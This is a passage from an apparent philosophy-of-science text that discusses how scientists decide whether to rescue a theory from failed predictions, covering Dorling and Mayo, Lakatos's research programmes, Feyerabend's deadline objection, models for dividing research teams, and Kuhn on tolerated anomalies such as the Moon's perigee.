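Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls the Moon example "Dorling's homework problem". The philosopher already knows that astronomers blamed H, and the exercise is to find probabilities that yield that verdict. In her view, this restates the astronomers' decision in terms of probability without showing that it was justified. Asking which probabilities are correct reopens Duhem's question of which assumption is false.

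Mayo points out that another astronomer with the same degrees of belief, but with T and H exchanged, would blame Newton's theory and keep H. This is true only if all the numbers are exchanged. Exchanging just 0.9 and 0.6 still leaves the blame on H, as the fourth row of the table shows. The second astronomer must also think that the observed speeding-up would be 50 times less likely if the Earth's rotation were disturbed than if Newton's theory were false. She would have had trouble defending that in 1853, when most known rivals to Newton's theory could not produce the effect at all. Mayo is right that the formulas permit this opinion, but the astronomer's colleagues could have asked which rivals she had in mind.

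Mayo also doubts the 0.9. The philosopher Abner Shimony advised leaving a large share of belief for theories that nobody has considered yet, and Dorling leaves only 0.1 for every alternative to Newton, known or unknown. Leaving a larger share doesn't change the blame much. If the astronomer starts with only 0.5 for Newton's theory and keeps the other numbers, she ends with 0.49 for it and 0.015 for H. The unknown theories are a bigger problem for r, because nobody can say what share of them would predict the anomaly. Hartmann, who defends Bayesian methods, concedes that a scientist has no starting probability for a theory nobody expected, and he doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution.

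Mayo's best point is that Dorling's figure of 0.003 for H makes it look as if astronomers had positive evidence that H was false. She thinks the anomaly by itself only left them with too little evidence to rule that out. They had only lukewarm support for H, so they could not fairly condemn Newton's theory, but they had not shown that anything was slowing the Earth either.

A small change to Dorling's example supports her. Dorling treats the observed speeding-up as certain, but its size was open to dispute. Peter Hansen used 12.8 arcseconds in his lunar tables, against 6.18 from theory, because he could not otherwise fit both the early eclipses and the later Greenwich observations. A later paper, *On the value of the secular acceleration of the mean longitude*, argued that the theoretical value fitted both equally well. Suppose the astronomer allows a 1 in 10 chance that the records are misleading,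 and that misleading records had a 1 in 20 chance of showing the reported effect. The astronomer's belief in Newton's theory still ends at 0.90, but the belief in H ends at 0.13, more than 40 times Dorling's figure, so H is no longer almost certainly false.

Mayo would replace degrees of belief with severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the result of a procedure that would very probably have exposed it if it were false. She would let scientists blame the theory only after the auxiliary hypotheses have passed such tests, and blame an auxiliary only after the claim that it is false has passed one. Otherwise, they should leave the matter open and do more experiments. Scott gave similar advice about Linus and his invisible funiculus.

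This describes laboratory practice better than Dorling's formulas do, since a scientist who suspects a leak tests for one. But it helps less while the question stays open, sometimes for decades, and astronomers have to decide whether to keep using Newton's theory in the meantime. To decide, they need some estimate of how strongly the anomaly counts against the theory.

### Consistent and stubborn

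Gershman, a psychologist, uses Strevens's formula to explain why ordinary people hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence. Psychologists usually treat this as a flaw caused by wishful thinking or crude rules of thumb. Gershman shows that it can also come from correct updating, if a person starts with a strong central belief and readily thinks of auxiliary hypotheses that would make the contrary evidence almost certain. He leaves aside the dispute over whether the Bayesian analysis is the right standard for scientists.

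People do seem to think the way his explanation requires. They favour hypotheses that rule out a lot. When Amy Perfors and Daniel Navarro asked people for rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000, such as "prime numbers", 83 per cent of the rules covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. People also prefer causes that always work. When Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville showed four-year-olds a cause that only sometimes produced its effect, the children rescued the belief that causes are reliable by inferring that something hidden was preventing the effect the rest of the time.

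On Gershman's account, "ad hoc" is just a label for hypotheses that were improbable beforehand and make the anomaly very probable, and the mathematics treats them like any others. The label fits both the Neptune hypothesis and Velikovsky's claim that whole cultures forgot their catastrophes. A follower who initially gave Velikovsky's theory a probability of 0.99 could update correctly on the missing records and remain convinced. Gershman accepts that strong initial assumptions can lead rational people to preposterous beliefs. Consistent reasoning by a rescue's defenders therefore reveals little about whether the rescue is sound, and anyone judging it has to examine the probabilities the defenders started from.

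### What the calculation offers before the outcome is known

No astronomer in the 1850s made Dorling's calculation. Dorling chose the numbers more than a century later, knowing that tidal friction was real. He describes the example as "quasi-historical" in the abstract of his 1979 paper, which PhilArchive reproduces. He checked that other plausible numbers lead to the same conclusion, but he also chose the example. The calculation shows that astronomers could have kept Newton's theory without being irrational. It does not show that they kept it for this reason, or that the same reasoning would usually have led them to the truth. That reasoning would also have protected Newton's law from Mercury's anomaly, since no worked-out rival explained the anomaly before 1915.

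Even with perfect inputs, the calculation would not have picked out the right rescue. H being false means only that something was disturbing the Earth's rotation, which could have been the tides, winds, mountains or the upper atmosphere. Choosing among them took separate physical arguments about how large each effect should be.

Dorling makes the larger claim that teaching scientists such calculations would prevent mistakes. This seems partly right, even without precise numbers. When a prediction fails, scientists tend to argue about how good the theory is. Using Dorling's formulas, they would also ask how well the rivals predicted the result and how easily each suspected fault could have produced it, and they can often answer both questions right away.

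The astronomers who photographed the 1919 solar eclipse reasoned in this way. At Sobral in Brazil, one telescope showed starlight bending near the Sun as Einstein predicted, while a slightly larger one gave a result closer to Newton's prediction. They blamed the larger telescope because heat could have distorted its mirror and shifted the images towards Newton's value, while it was very hard to think of a fault that could have shifted the other telescope's images towards Einstein's. They had no direct evidence of the distortion at the time, and Dorling notes that nobody investigated whether the smaller mirror had distorted in the opposite direction. Their argument was still better than a preference for Einstein, because others could check it by examining the mirrors and the photographic plates.

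The formulas also apply to a long run of rescues. Suppose a theory starts at a probability of 0.9 and meets a series of anomalies, each involving a different auxiliary hypothesis with a probability of 0.6. Each time, 1/50 of the belief in the rivals belongs to theories that predicted the anomaly. If different rivals succeed each time, roughly at random, the theory can survive about 74 anomalies before its probability drops below one half. If the same small group of rivals predicts every anomaly, it drops below one half at the seventh, because each success increases that group's share of belief. The theory's defenders could make all seven rescues consistently and with good reason, but they would still have to take account of the rivals' record of correct predictions.

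## Lakatos's view that the verdict comes only with time

Dorling's formulas deal with one failed prediction at a time, and they handle a run of failures only by repeating the calculation. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who joined Popper's department at the London School of Economics, thought the run was the right thing to judge. He kept Popper's demand that a rescue should have new testable content, but applied it to a whole series of theories. He also denied that anyone could settle a theory's fate on the day of a test.

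### The core, the belt and the plan

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, calls such a series a research programme. Its members share a hard core, which scientists agree not to blame when a prediction fails. The core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravity. Scientists instead change the protective belt around the core, which consists of auxiliary hypotheses about such things as the number of planets or the bending of light in the atmosphere. They spare the core by choice, not because they have shown it to be true, and Lakatos thought they might have to give up the core if the programme stopped predicting anything new.

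A programme also has what Lakatos calls a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving the belt that scientists can draw up before any anomaly forces them to. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed Sun. His third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first without any pull between them. Next he replaced the points with solid balls, which raised mathematical difficulties that, in Lakatos's account, delayed his book by more than ten years. He then let the balls spin and wobble, and let the planets pull on one another. He started to compare the results anxiously with observations only after these steps. Lakatos thinks Newton must have known that the early models were false, and roughly how he would replace them.

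With a plan of this kind, colleagues can check early whether a change was on the list before the anomaly appeared. If it was, nobody invented it merely to remove the anomaly. Planck's radiation formula of 1900 is an example of a change made without a plan. It fitted the measured glow of hot bodies better than the accepted law did, but it belonged to no wider theory, and Planck thought it would have only formal significance as long as it was just a lucky guess. He began looking for a physical meaning the same day, and the search led to quantum theory. However, the check does not distinguish Neptune from Vulcan, because looking for another body when a planet strays from its predicted path was a standard part of the Newtonian plan, and Le Verrier followed it both times.

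### What makes a series progressive

Let C be the core and B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on the successive belts. The theories in the series are then C with B₁, C with B₂, and so on. For the programme to be progressive, Lakatos requires that:

- each theory keeps what its predecessor got right, within the limits of observational error;
- each theory predicts some new fact that its predecessor did not;
- at least every now and then, one of these new predictions turns out to be true.

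A programme's content therefore has to grow at every step, but its new predictions need to be confirmed only occasionally. A programme is degenerating if its changes predict nothing new, or if they make new predictions that keep failing. Lakatos had first defined a progressive series of theories more strictly, requiring every new theory to lead to an actual discovery. He relaxed this for whole programmes because several predictions from a good idea may fail before an observation supports it. He did not say how many failures to allow, and Feyerabend attacked this omission.

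A fact counts as new only if it was improbable, or even impossible, in the light of earlier knowledge. Someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that the next will also be white has not made progress. Edmond Halley did make progress when he used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after both men were dead. Zahar later amended the definition so that some facts scientists already knew could also count as new.

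Lakatos, once a committed Stalinist, used Marxism as his standard example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society and that socialist societies would have no revolutions of their own. The first revolution came in Russia instead, and East Germans and Hungarians later rose against their socialist governments. According to Lakatos, Marxists explained these events only after they happened, and none of the explanations led to a successful new prediction.

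### The planet that misbehaves

Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines a physicist working before Einstein who calculates the path of a newly discovered small planet, but the planet does not follow it. The physicist keeps Newton's laws and proposes that a second, unseen planet is pulling on the first. He works out its mass and orbit, but it is too small for any existing telescope, so an astronomer applies for a grant and spends three years building a larger one. The proposal is reasonable because the assumption that astronomers have found every nearby body is much less well supported than Newton's laws, and a similar proposal led to the discovery of Neptune.

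The new telescope shows nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and asks for a satellite to look for it. This is also defensible, since a cloud could block the telescope's view and nobody has checked for one. When the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field in that region disturbed its instruments. The instruments may be new and rest on a theory that has had little testing, so it makes sense to doubt them before doubting Newton. A second satellite finds no magnetic field. Either the physicist thinks of another explanation, or the episode is forgotten in old journals.

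At each stage the physicist gives up an assumption with less support than Newton's laws and replaces it with one that predicts something an observer can look for. Every one of these rescues is legitimate by Popper's rule. But when one candidate fails, the physicist can always propose another, because Newton's theory rules out the planet's actual path only if no other cause is acting on it, and no search can establish that there is none anywhere in the universe.

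Two years earlier, Lakatos had given the story a happier ending in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). In that version the physicist blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments, and his final proposal is "possibly corroborated". Lakatos called the series an outstanding success. He seems to have confused the two endings. About thirty pages after telling the gloomier version, he cites it as an example of a progressive series and says that observers eventually verified every prediction, although in the story they had found nothing.

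The slip supports Lakatos's view better than either version does alone. The physicist makes nearly the same proposals in both versions, and only the later observations make one series a triumph and the other a string of failures. A colleague judging the dust cloud on the day he proposed it could not have known which series it belonged to.

The physicist would still have learned something from each failure. The cloud can explain why the telescope didn't show the planet only if both exist, and the magnetic field is needed only to explain why the satellite missed the cloud. Suppose she starts by giving the planet a 50 per cent chance of existing, a cloud a 10 per cent chance of lying in the way, and the satellite a 10 per cent chance of missing such a cloud. If the telescope was certain to show the planet unless a cloud hid it, its failure lowers the planet's probability to about 9 per cent,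 and the satellite's failure lowers it to about 1 per cent. These failures count heavily against this planet but much less against Newton's laws, because she can drop the planet and look for another cause. She can therefore lose faith in a rescue long before she has good reason to doubt the theory's core.

### Why refutation is not rejection

Lakatos called the hope for an immediate verdict "instant rationality" and thought it utopian. He found it in philosophers who wanted scientists to prove their theories before publishing them, and in those who hoped a machine could instantly calculate a theory's probability from the evidence. He also found it in the simpler version of Popper's view, on which a failed test eliminates a theory at once.

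Lakatos argued that a failed test is not enough reason to stop working on a programme, because it doesn't show which of the assumptions behind the prediction is wrong (Duhem's problem). When Newton published his theory, everyone knew that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion. The physicist Walter Kaufmann announced measurements that contradicted special relativity in the year Einstein published it. Lakatos thought that even degeneration was not enough to eliminate a programme unless a rival explained what the old programme explained, predicted further facts, and got some of those predictions right.

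The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) questions whether Lakatos always held that a theory should be kept until there is a better one. He seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism although nobody had a better theory of how capitalism would end. Demanding a replacement would be odd here, since a person can admit that she does not know. An astronomer who needs to predict eclipses has a stronger reason to keep a faulty theory until she finds a replacement.

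Lakatos thought a young programme deserves particular patience. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of tiny particles, lagged for decades behind a rival that described heat without reference to particles. It overtook that rival only in 1905, when Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of small grains in a liquid. Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights took about a century to recover from apparent disproof. Lakatos would shelter a new programme from a powerful rival if it would count as progressive in the rival's absence.

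This patience is harder to justify for a typical rescue, which protects an old theory. Newton's programme was more than 170 years old when Le Verrier turned to Mercury, and had already had plenty of time to produce results. Lakatos still allowed old programmes to hold out for a long time, because talented scientists can keep inventing changes with new content, and nobody can predict when one will succeed.

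He also came to doubt that scientists can always tell at once whether a prediction is new. In the 1880s Johann Balmer found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Niels Bohr later derived the formula from a theory in which the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies. At first this looked like a new interpretation of a known fact. Once Bohr's programme had succeeded elsewhere, physicists could regard the energy levels themselves as a discovery. If Lakatos is right about this, scientists may be unable to settle even whether a rescue has new content at the time it is proposed.

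### Experiments that became crucial later

Lakatos argued that scientists can recognise only in retrospect that an experiment decided between two theories, after one research programme has outperformed the other, although textbooks often describe such experiments as settling the matter immediately. In 1802 Thomas Young claimed to have decided between the particle and wave theories of light by passing light through two narrow slits. The two beams produced bright and dark bands where they overlapped, as waves should. Physicists accepted his claim only much later, after Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and defenders of the particle theory could not match its predictions.

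The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 has a more complicated history. In 1881, Michelson had first tried to decide between two theories of the ether. According to Fresnel, the Earth moves through an ether at rest, so an "ether wind" should blow past it. George Stokes thought that the Earth drags the nearby ether along, so there should be no wind at the surface. Michelson detected none and announced that Stokes was right. Lorentz then showed that Fresnel's theory implied only half the effect Michelson had expected, so the result did not rule it out. He also showed that Stokes's theory contradicted itself.

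Michelson and Morley's improved experiment again found no ether wind, and Michelson concluded that Fresnel's explanation was wrong. But Stokes's theory implied a wind higher up, and when Michelson looked for one in 1897, he did not find it. In sixteen years he had changed his mind about which theory his measurements supported, rejecting Stokes's and returning to Fresnel's, and he was willing to accept Lorentz's contraction hypothesis to save it.

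Einstein's special relativity explained the missing wind and predicted many other things that physicists then confirmed. Lakatos writes that people came to see the result as "the greatest negative experiment in the history of science" only after this. When Michelson won the Nobel Prize in 1907 for his precision instruments and the measurements he made with them, neither the presentation speeches nor his lecture mentioned the experiment. When Dayton Miller announced in 1925 that he had detected an ether wind after all, the physicists in his audience still sided with Einstein. Lakatos thought this reasonable, because one awkward result does not cancel a long record of successful predictions.

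Physicists in the 1880s could not tell which theory the experiment would finally count against, but the result could be recognized as a serious anomaly long before anyone knew which theory would explain it. Lorentz worked on it for years, and in 1900 Lord Kelvin called it the one cloud in the otherwise clear sky of the ether theory.

### Keeping score

Lakatos thought scientists could still judge a programme on its record so far. At any time, they can list what each programme has predicted, which predictions have succeeded or failed, and which changes its defenders made only to fit known results. He thought honesty required them to keep this record public, but not to join the side that was ahead. A scientist could keep working on a degenerating programme in the hope of reviving it, provided she admitted how badly it was doing. When critics pressed him, he said the philosopher's job was to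 appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or their funders.

Such a record would have been useful to astronomers studying Mercury. In August 1846 the Neptune hypothesis had no confirmed sighting, so the record would not have distinguished it from the Vulcan hypothesis of 1859. But astronomers sighted Neptune within weeks. By 1910 they had been proposing unseen matter to explain Mercury's motion for half a century, and none of their proposals had led to a confirmed new prediction, so they could have called this line of rescues degenerating five years before Einstein explained the anomaly.

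Whether the same score counted against Newton's theory depends on what one includes. Lakatos defines a programme by its core, so the record of Newton's programme also includes its successes with Halley's comet and Neptune, and the failures over Mercury look minor beside them. An astronomer who counted only the attempts to explain Mercury would have seen nothing but failure. A programme can therefore score well as a whole while one of its rescues is going badly, and in this case that rescue concerned the anomaly that mattered.

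The neutrino shows that a correct proposal can score poorly for a time. Pauli's proposal did have one early success, when experiments published in 1934 supported the sharp upper limit it implied for the energies of electrons in beta decay. Enrico Fermi then built a fuller theory on it, but his first version disagreed sharply with the best available data, which came from the radioactive substance radium E. In 1936 the American physicist Robert Shankland reported results that seemed to count against the conservation of energy in individual atomic events. Paul Dirac welcomed them and mocked the neutrino as a device for making the energy balance. Bohr, who for years had been ready to abandon energy conservation, now defended the neutrino in public.

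Lakatos thinks Bohr's support was premature, because nobody in 1936 could have found serious signs that Fermi's programme was progressive. But Bohr was right. Physicists had been testing the theory on radium E, which later turned out to be a very unusual and misleading case. Bohr also had good evidence that didn't come from Fermi's own predictions, so simply counting those predictions would have missed it. His colleagues in Copenhagen had repeated Shankland's experiment and rejected his results, and physicists were using quantum theory successfully elsewhere without giving up conservation.

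### A verdict on the IQ debate

Lakatos also encouraged others to apply his criterion to disputes that were still open. The philosopher Peter Urbach, one of his followers, worked closely with him on a study of IQ research, published in 1974. What Urbach called the environmentalist programme explained differences in average test scores between groups by differences in living conditions, while the rival hereditarian programme attributed them to genes. Urbach judged that the environmentalist programme was degenerating, at least in comparison with its rival. In Lakatos's sense of the word, its defenders had mostly been explaining results after they appeared and had not made new predictions that succeeded.

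Thirteen years later James Flynn compared the test scores of successive generations in 14 countries. Average scores had risen in all of them, by 5 to 25 points in a single generation. A gain of 15 points moves an average scorer above about 84 per cent of the population. A country's genes change very little in one or two generations, so the gains must have come almost entirely from the environment.

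Flynn's result shows that the environment can produce a large difference in average scores between two groups even if genes explain most of the differences within each group. Suppose genes explain most of the differences in score within one generation, and better conditions then add 15 points to every score in the next. The increase doesn't change the differences within that next generation, so genes still explain most of them, but the 15-point gap between the generations is entirely environmental. Evidence that scores are strongly heritable within groups therefore cannot, on its own, show that a gap between groups is genetic.

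The result does not show what causes any particular gap between groups living at the same time. Whatever raised scores between generations may have affected both groups equally, in which case it would not explain the difference between them. Flynn's comparison also did not identify which features of the environment were responsible. The result does not show that people had become much more intelligent either, and Flynn concluded that the tests measure something with only a weak causal link to intelligence.

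The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Urbach's paper something of an "own goal" and says Flynn's discovery spectacularly vindicated the environmentalist programme. This overstates the result by Lakatos's own rules, because a programme earns credit for predicting new facts, and a surprising result that turns out to fit the programme is not a successful prediction. The gains Flynn found were a serious anomaly for anyone who thought only genes could produce large differences between groups, but a hereditarian who allowed the environment some influence could accept them and still think genes caused a particular gap.

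Urbach may therefore have been right about how the programmes stood in 1974, and Lakatos always allowed that a degenerating programme could recover. But a reader who took Urbach's verdict as a reason to doubt that the environment could have large effects on average scores would have been badly misled.

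## Feyerabend's objection that a verdict without a deadline forbids nothing

Urbach judged environmentalist research on IQ to be degenerating thirteen years before Flynn published his findings. If universities had ended the research because of that verdict, they would have done so before its most favourable evidence appeared. If they were free to ignore the verdict, it is hard to see what purpose it served. Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher and close friend of Lakatos, thought every judgement of Lakatos's kind faces this difficulty.

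### The dilemma

Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, published in 1970, turns Lakatos's argument for patience against Lakatos himself. A programme that looks degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance, so scientists need to know how long to wait before they act on a bad verdict. Lakatos could answer in two ways:

- **Set a time limit.** Scientists would then drop some programmes that were about to recover, and the argument for patience would count against the limit. As Feyerabend puts it, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"
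- **Set no limit.** Scientists could then keep any programme for as long as they liked, and the standard would forbid nothing. Feyerabend calls such a standard a "verbal ornament".

Feyerabend repeated the argument in *Against Method* (1975), which he dedicated to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist". He wrote that it is legitimate to leave a degenerating programme for a better rival and just as legitimate to stay, because the programme may recover, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. He agreed with much of Lakatos's picture of science. He thought scientists should be free to keep ideas that are in trouble, and to propose new ones even when the accepted view seems flawless. But he objected that Lakatos presented this freedom as a set of rules.

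The argument shows that any particular deadline would be arbitrary, not that waiting is always as good as stopping. Someone waiting for a bus can't name the exact minute at which she should start walking, yet after two hours she should walk. But she knows roughly how often buses come, while scientists have no timetable for recoveries. Prout's hypothesis took about a century to recover. In the early 1960s Lakatos thought that a theory reaches a natural "saturation point" after which people reject it. According to Motterlini in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, Lakatos had given up this idea by 1970 because nobody can predict the limits of human imagination in inventing new theories.

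A single rescue sometimes has a natural end. The eclipse photographs gave astronomers a good reason to stop looking for Vulcan in 1908, but no reason to stop proposing dust as the explanation for Mercury's orbit. Feyerabend's argument is much stronger against deadlines for programmes, whose defenders can always move on to another auxiliary hypothesis.

### Appraisal without advice

Lakatos's reply was that "appraisal does not imply advice". Scientists could work on whatever they liked, provided they admitted its failures openly.

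Critics thought this conceded the objection. Motterlini, in *For and Against Method*, traces several of their jokes to the original papers. Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, compared him to a cookbook writer who tells readers they need not follow the recipes but should record whatever they do. Feyerabend said that by this rule a thief could steal as much as he wanted and still count as honest, as long as he admitted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the analogy of a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone.

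A public record can do more than these comparisons suggest. Lenders use credit ratings, for example, even though a rating doesn't forbid anyone to borrow. The duty to admit failures also rules out some conduct, and colleagues can check right away whether someone has complied. An astronomer in 1878 who cited Lescarbault's sighting of Vulcan but left out the failure to see a transit on 22 March 1877 would have broken that duty. The duty doesn't settle how people who read the record should act.

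In 1971, Lakatos told critics that he was not giving advice, but that same year he wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from defenders of degenerating programmes and that research foundations should refuse them money. He expected the papers to contain only restatements or ad hoc adjustments. Feyerabend pointed out that Lakatos's standards forbid nothing by themselves, but that cautious institutions could use them to make a degenerating programme almost impossible to continue. He was right that Lakatos could not consistently leave scientists free to work on such a programme while urging institutions to reject it, because that freedom means little to a scientist who needs a laboratory and cannot get a grant.

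The two friends had planned a book in which Feyerabend would attack rationalism and Lakatos would defend it, but Lakatos died in February 1974 without writing his half. Lakatos had seen drafts of Feyerabend's argument over the last six years of his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his surviving letters contain cheerful threats to demolish the argument but no counterargument.

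### Advice for a whole field

Musgrave tried to supply the missing reply in *Method or Madness?* (1976). He argued that appraisals do imply advice for the scientific community, but not for each of its members. A field can favour the programme that is doing better without telling any individual to join it. Motterlini finds a similar idea in Lakatos and Worrall, that a field should give the better programme most but not all of its resources.

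A programme's record supports this advice only if programmes that have made progress lately will probably make more. Lakatos had said that Popper needed a "whiff" of this sort of reasoning, from past success to truth or future success, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos needed it just as much. A discussion note, *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), questions every premise of Musgrave's argument, although its author does not think that a methodology should give no advice.

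Worrall later offered historical evidence for the assumption, and Motterlini summarises it. Worrall claimed that in physics, nobody who stuck to a highly degenerating programme when a progressive alternative was available has ever reversed the situation. General ideas such as atomism have come back after long decline, but only as parts of new programmes.

If this is right, it is the best answer to Feyerabend's butterfly. But the kinetic theory of heat recovered after decades behind its rival, so Worrall would have to say that it was never highly degenerating. Unless he can define "highly" without looking at the outcome, the claim can't help anyone judge a programme at the time. The historical record is also a biased sample. A programme that everyone has left cannot recover, so if physicists usually abandon degenerating programmes, there will be few recoveries even if many were possible.

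Musgrave wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Lakatos with one other author. The article's June 2026 revision mentions his 1976 attempt and still calls the dilemma "very much, an open problem" for Lakatos's methodology.

### Dividing the effort

Feyerabend asked when scientists should leave a programme, which makes it sound as if they all had to leave together. Kitcher (1990) and Strevens (2003) asked instead how many scientists should work on each programme.

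Suppose ten teams want to solve a problem. Programme A is progressing and programme B is degenerating, and all the teams agree that there is an 80 per cent chance that the solution lies with A and a 20 per cent chance that it lies with B. A team on the right programme has a 30 per cent chance of finding the solution within ten years, whatever the other teams do. A team on the wrong programme has no chance. If n teams work on A and the rest on B, the chance that at least one team succeeds is

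0.8 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 77.7% |
| 9 | 1 | 82.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 85.6% |
| 7 | 3 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 85.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 83.2% |

The field does best with three teams on B, although everyone thinks B is probably wrong. As more teams join a programme, they duplicate more of one another's work. An eighth team on A would add about 2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the third team on B adds about 3.

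Nobody in this example needs a deadline, because the best division of teams changes with the evidence. If ten years pass without a solution, the chance that B is right rises from 20 to 51 per cent, since seven teams have failed on A and only three on B. If new evidence had instead cut B's chance to 5 per cent at the start, it would have been best to put one team on B, and below about 4 per cent, none. With 20 teams instead of ten, that cut-off falls to about 0.1 per cent, so a weak programme that a small field should drop can be worth keeping in a large one.

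Kitcher and Strevens also argued that ambition can help divide scientists well between programmes, because a scientist who wants credit for a discovery may prefer a less crowded one. Ambition isn't enough in the ten-team example. Suppose all the credit goes to one of the successful teams, each equally likely to get it. If all ten teams work on A, each has a 7.8 per cent chance of the credit, and a team that moved to B would have only 6 per cent. With 20 teams, the chance on A would drop to 4 per cent, and some would move. A small field may therefore need somebody to pay scientists to work on the programme they think less likely to succeed.

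In a paper on how Feyerabend would distribute research money, Shaw objects that models like Kitcher's and Strevens's assume people can predict what future research will contain. He uses Feyerabend's arguments to show that people predict this much less well than the models require. The example does need such predictions, since the best division follows from the 20 and 30 per cent figures.

Moderate errors don't matter much, however. If B's chance was really 5 per cent and the field still put three teams on it, the chance of success would be 90.5 per cent instead of the best possible 92.7. The loss could be much greater if the field had badly misjudged how hard the problem was, or if neither programme held the solution.

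Shaw suggests giving out research money by lottery. If each of the ten teams tossed a coin to choose between A and B, the chance of a solution would average 80 per cent, which is worse than the best division of teams but better than putting them all on A. If a third programme with no chance of success were added and each team drew one of the three at random, the average would drop to 65 per cent. Someone still has to judge which programmes are promising enough to enter the lottery.

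### Working on a programme and believing it

Feyerabend's dilemma is most serious for decisions that are hard to reverse. When a field stops working on a programme, the programme's specialists retire and students no longer learn its methods. Beliefs are much easier to reverse, since a scientist can lower her confidence in a theory this year and raise it next year if the evidence improves, and the programme need not lose anything in the meantime. Scientists therefore need not delay judging a theory because it might recover later, though that possibility is a reason to keep working on it.

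A verdict without a deadline can still forbid something. In 1910 an astronomer could reasonably have kept looking for unseen matter near the Sun, but she should not have told her students that such matter explained Mercury's motion. This defence of Lakatos assumes that a programme's record is evidence of its truth, which most people who judge theories by their predictions already accept.

The distinction is less helpful to someone deciding which work to fund, because money granted to one programme can't go to another. Duerr and Fischer ask whose perspective we should take when weighing the gains and costs of such work, a question they think most accounts avoid. A doctoral student who needs a result in four years and a government agency that can wait for twenty may reasonably make different choices about the same programme.

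Funders already set deadlines, because grants run out. A funder that refuses to renew a grant after five years withdraws only its own support, and the programme may continue with money from another funder. This is a sensible way to handle arbitrary time limits as long as funders judge programmes differently. If they all apply Lakatos's standards in the same way, a degenerating programme will lose all its funding at about the same time, which is the outcome Feyerabend feared.

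It is harder to say how much money to set aside for programmes that seem to be failing. In the ten-team example we can calculate that the best share is 30 per cent, but only because the example states the chance that the weaker programme is right. A real funder has to estimate that chance, largely from the programme's record, and a programme that is about to recover can have the same record as one that never will.

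## Kuhn on anomalies that scientists tolerate

Lakatos and Feyerabend argued about how long scientists may keep a theory that is in trouble. Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science, described what scientists actually do with such a theory. In *The Response to Crisis*, the eighth chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) says that they usually set its anomalies aside and get on with other work. They turn against a theory only after a crisis, in which the field loses confidence that its framework can solve the anomalies. If people can recognise a crisis while it is happening, it might warn them that a theory's rescues are failing.

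### Why every theory has anomalies

Kuhn calls a framework a "paradigm". It includes a main theory and the instruments, methods and model solutions that students learn with it. Most research, which he calls normal science, applies the framework more widely and more precisely. Schindler's *Normal Science* explains Kuhn's view with a jigsaw puzzle. The player assumes that the pieces fit together, and cutting off their edges doesn't count as a solution. If she fails, people blame her and not the puzzle.

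A framework that had solved all its problems would leave scientists with nothing to research. Kuhn thinks this has nearly happened a few times, as in geometric optics, which treats light as rays. Such fields soon stopped producing research problems and became tools for engineers. Any framework that still supports research therefore has observations it cannot yet explain. Scientists who trust the framework see these observations as puzzles, while those who doubt it see them as evidence against it, which Kuhn calls "counterinstances". For example, Einstein saw counterinstances in the same results that Lorentz and FitzGerald treated as puzzles. Kuhn concludes that either no theory ever faces a counterinstance or every theory always does.

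The existence of an anomaly is therefore almost no evidence that a theory is failing. Kuhn adds that a scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly she noticed would seldom finish important work. Most anomalies eventually disappear, often for reasons nobody could have foreseen. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* and the chapter after it, he compares changing frameworks to retooling a factory, which is too expensive to do without a pressing reason.

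Kuhn also claims that scientists give up a framework only when they accept another, after comparing the two with nature and with each other. Lakatos agreed that only Einstein's theory made scientists reject Newton's. But Kuhn's claim is partly a definition. He says that scientists could not reject a framework without a replacement "and still remain scientists", so no scientist could be a counterexample. The claim is also more plausible about the theories scientists use than about the ones they believe.

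### The Moon's perigee

Kuhn's main example of justified patience is the motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth. The perigee circles the Earth in about 8.85 years (Kol 2025, *The simplest complexity*). Newton realised that the Sun's pull causes this motion, but his published method gave only half the observed rate. Kuhn writes that Europe's best mathematical physicists struggled with the gap for sixty years. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law, but "no one took these proposals very seriously". Then the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that only the mathematics had been wrong.

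The mistake was easy to make. Let m be the length of the Moon's orbit divided by the length of the year, about 0.075. In modern notation, each time the Moon goes round the Earth, its perigee advances by a fraction of a circle equal to

(3/4)m² + (225/32)m³ + further terms.

The first term alone gives the perigee a period of nearly 18 years, twice the true value. The second term adds 70 per cent to the first and cuts the period to about 10.5 years. Although m³ is 13 times smaller than m², the second term's coefficient is more than nine times larger. Later terms account for most of the remaining discrepancy. The false auxiliary hypothesis was that mathematicians could safely ignore everything after the first term.

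Kuhn's account of how people reacted is less accurate. Nauenberg (2015), in *The Reception of Newton's Principia*, reports that Newton was vague about the discrepancy in the first two editions of his book. He didn't add that the Moon's perigee moves about twice as fast as he had calculated until the third edition, in 1726, so his readers had no plain statement of the problem for almost forty years.

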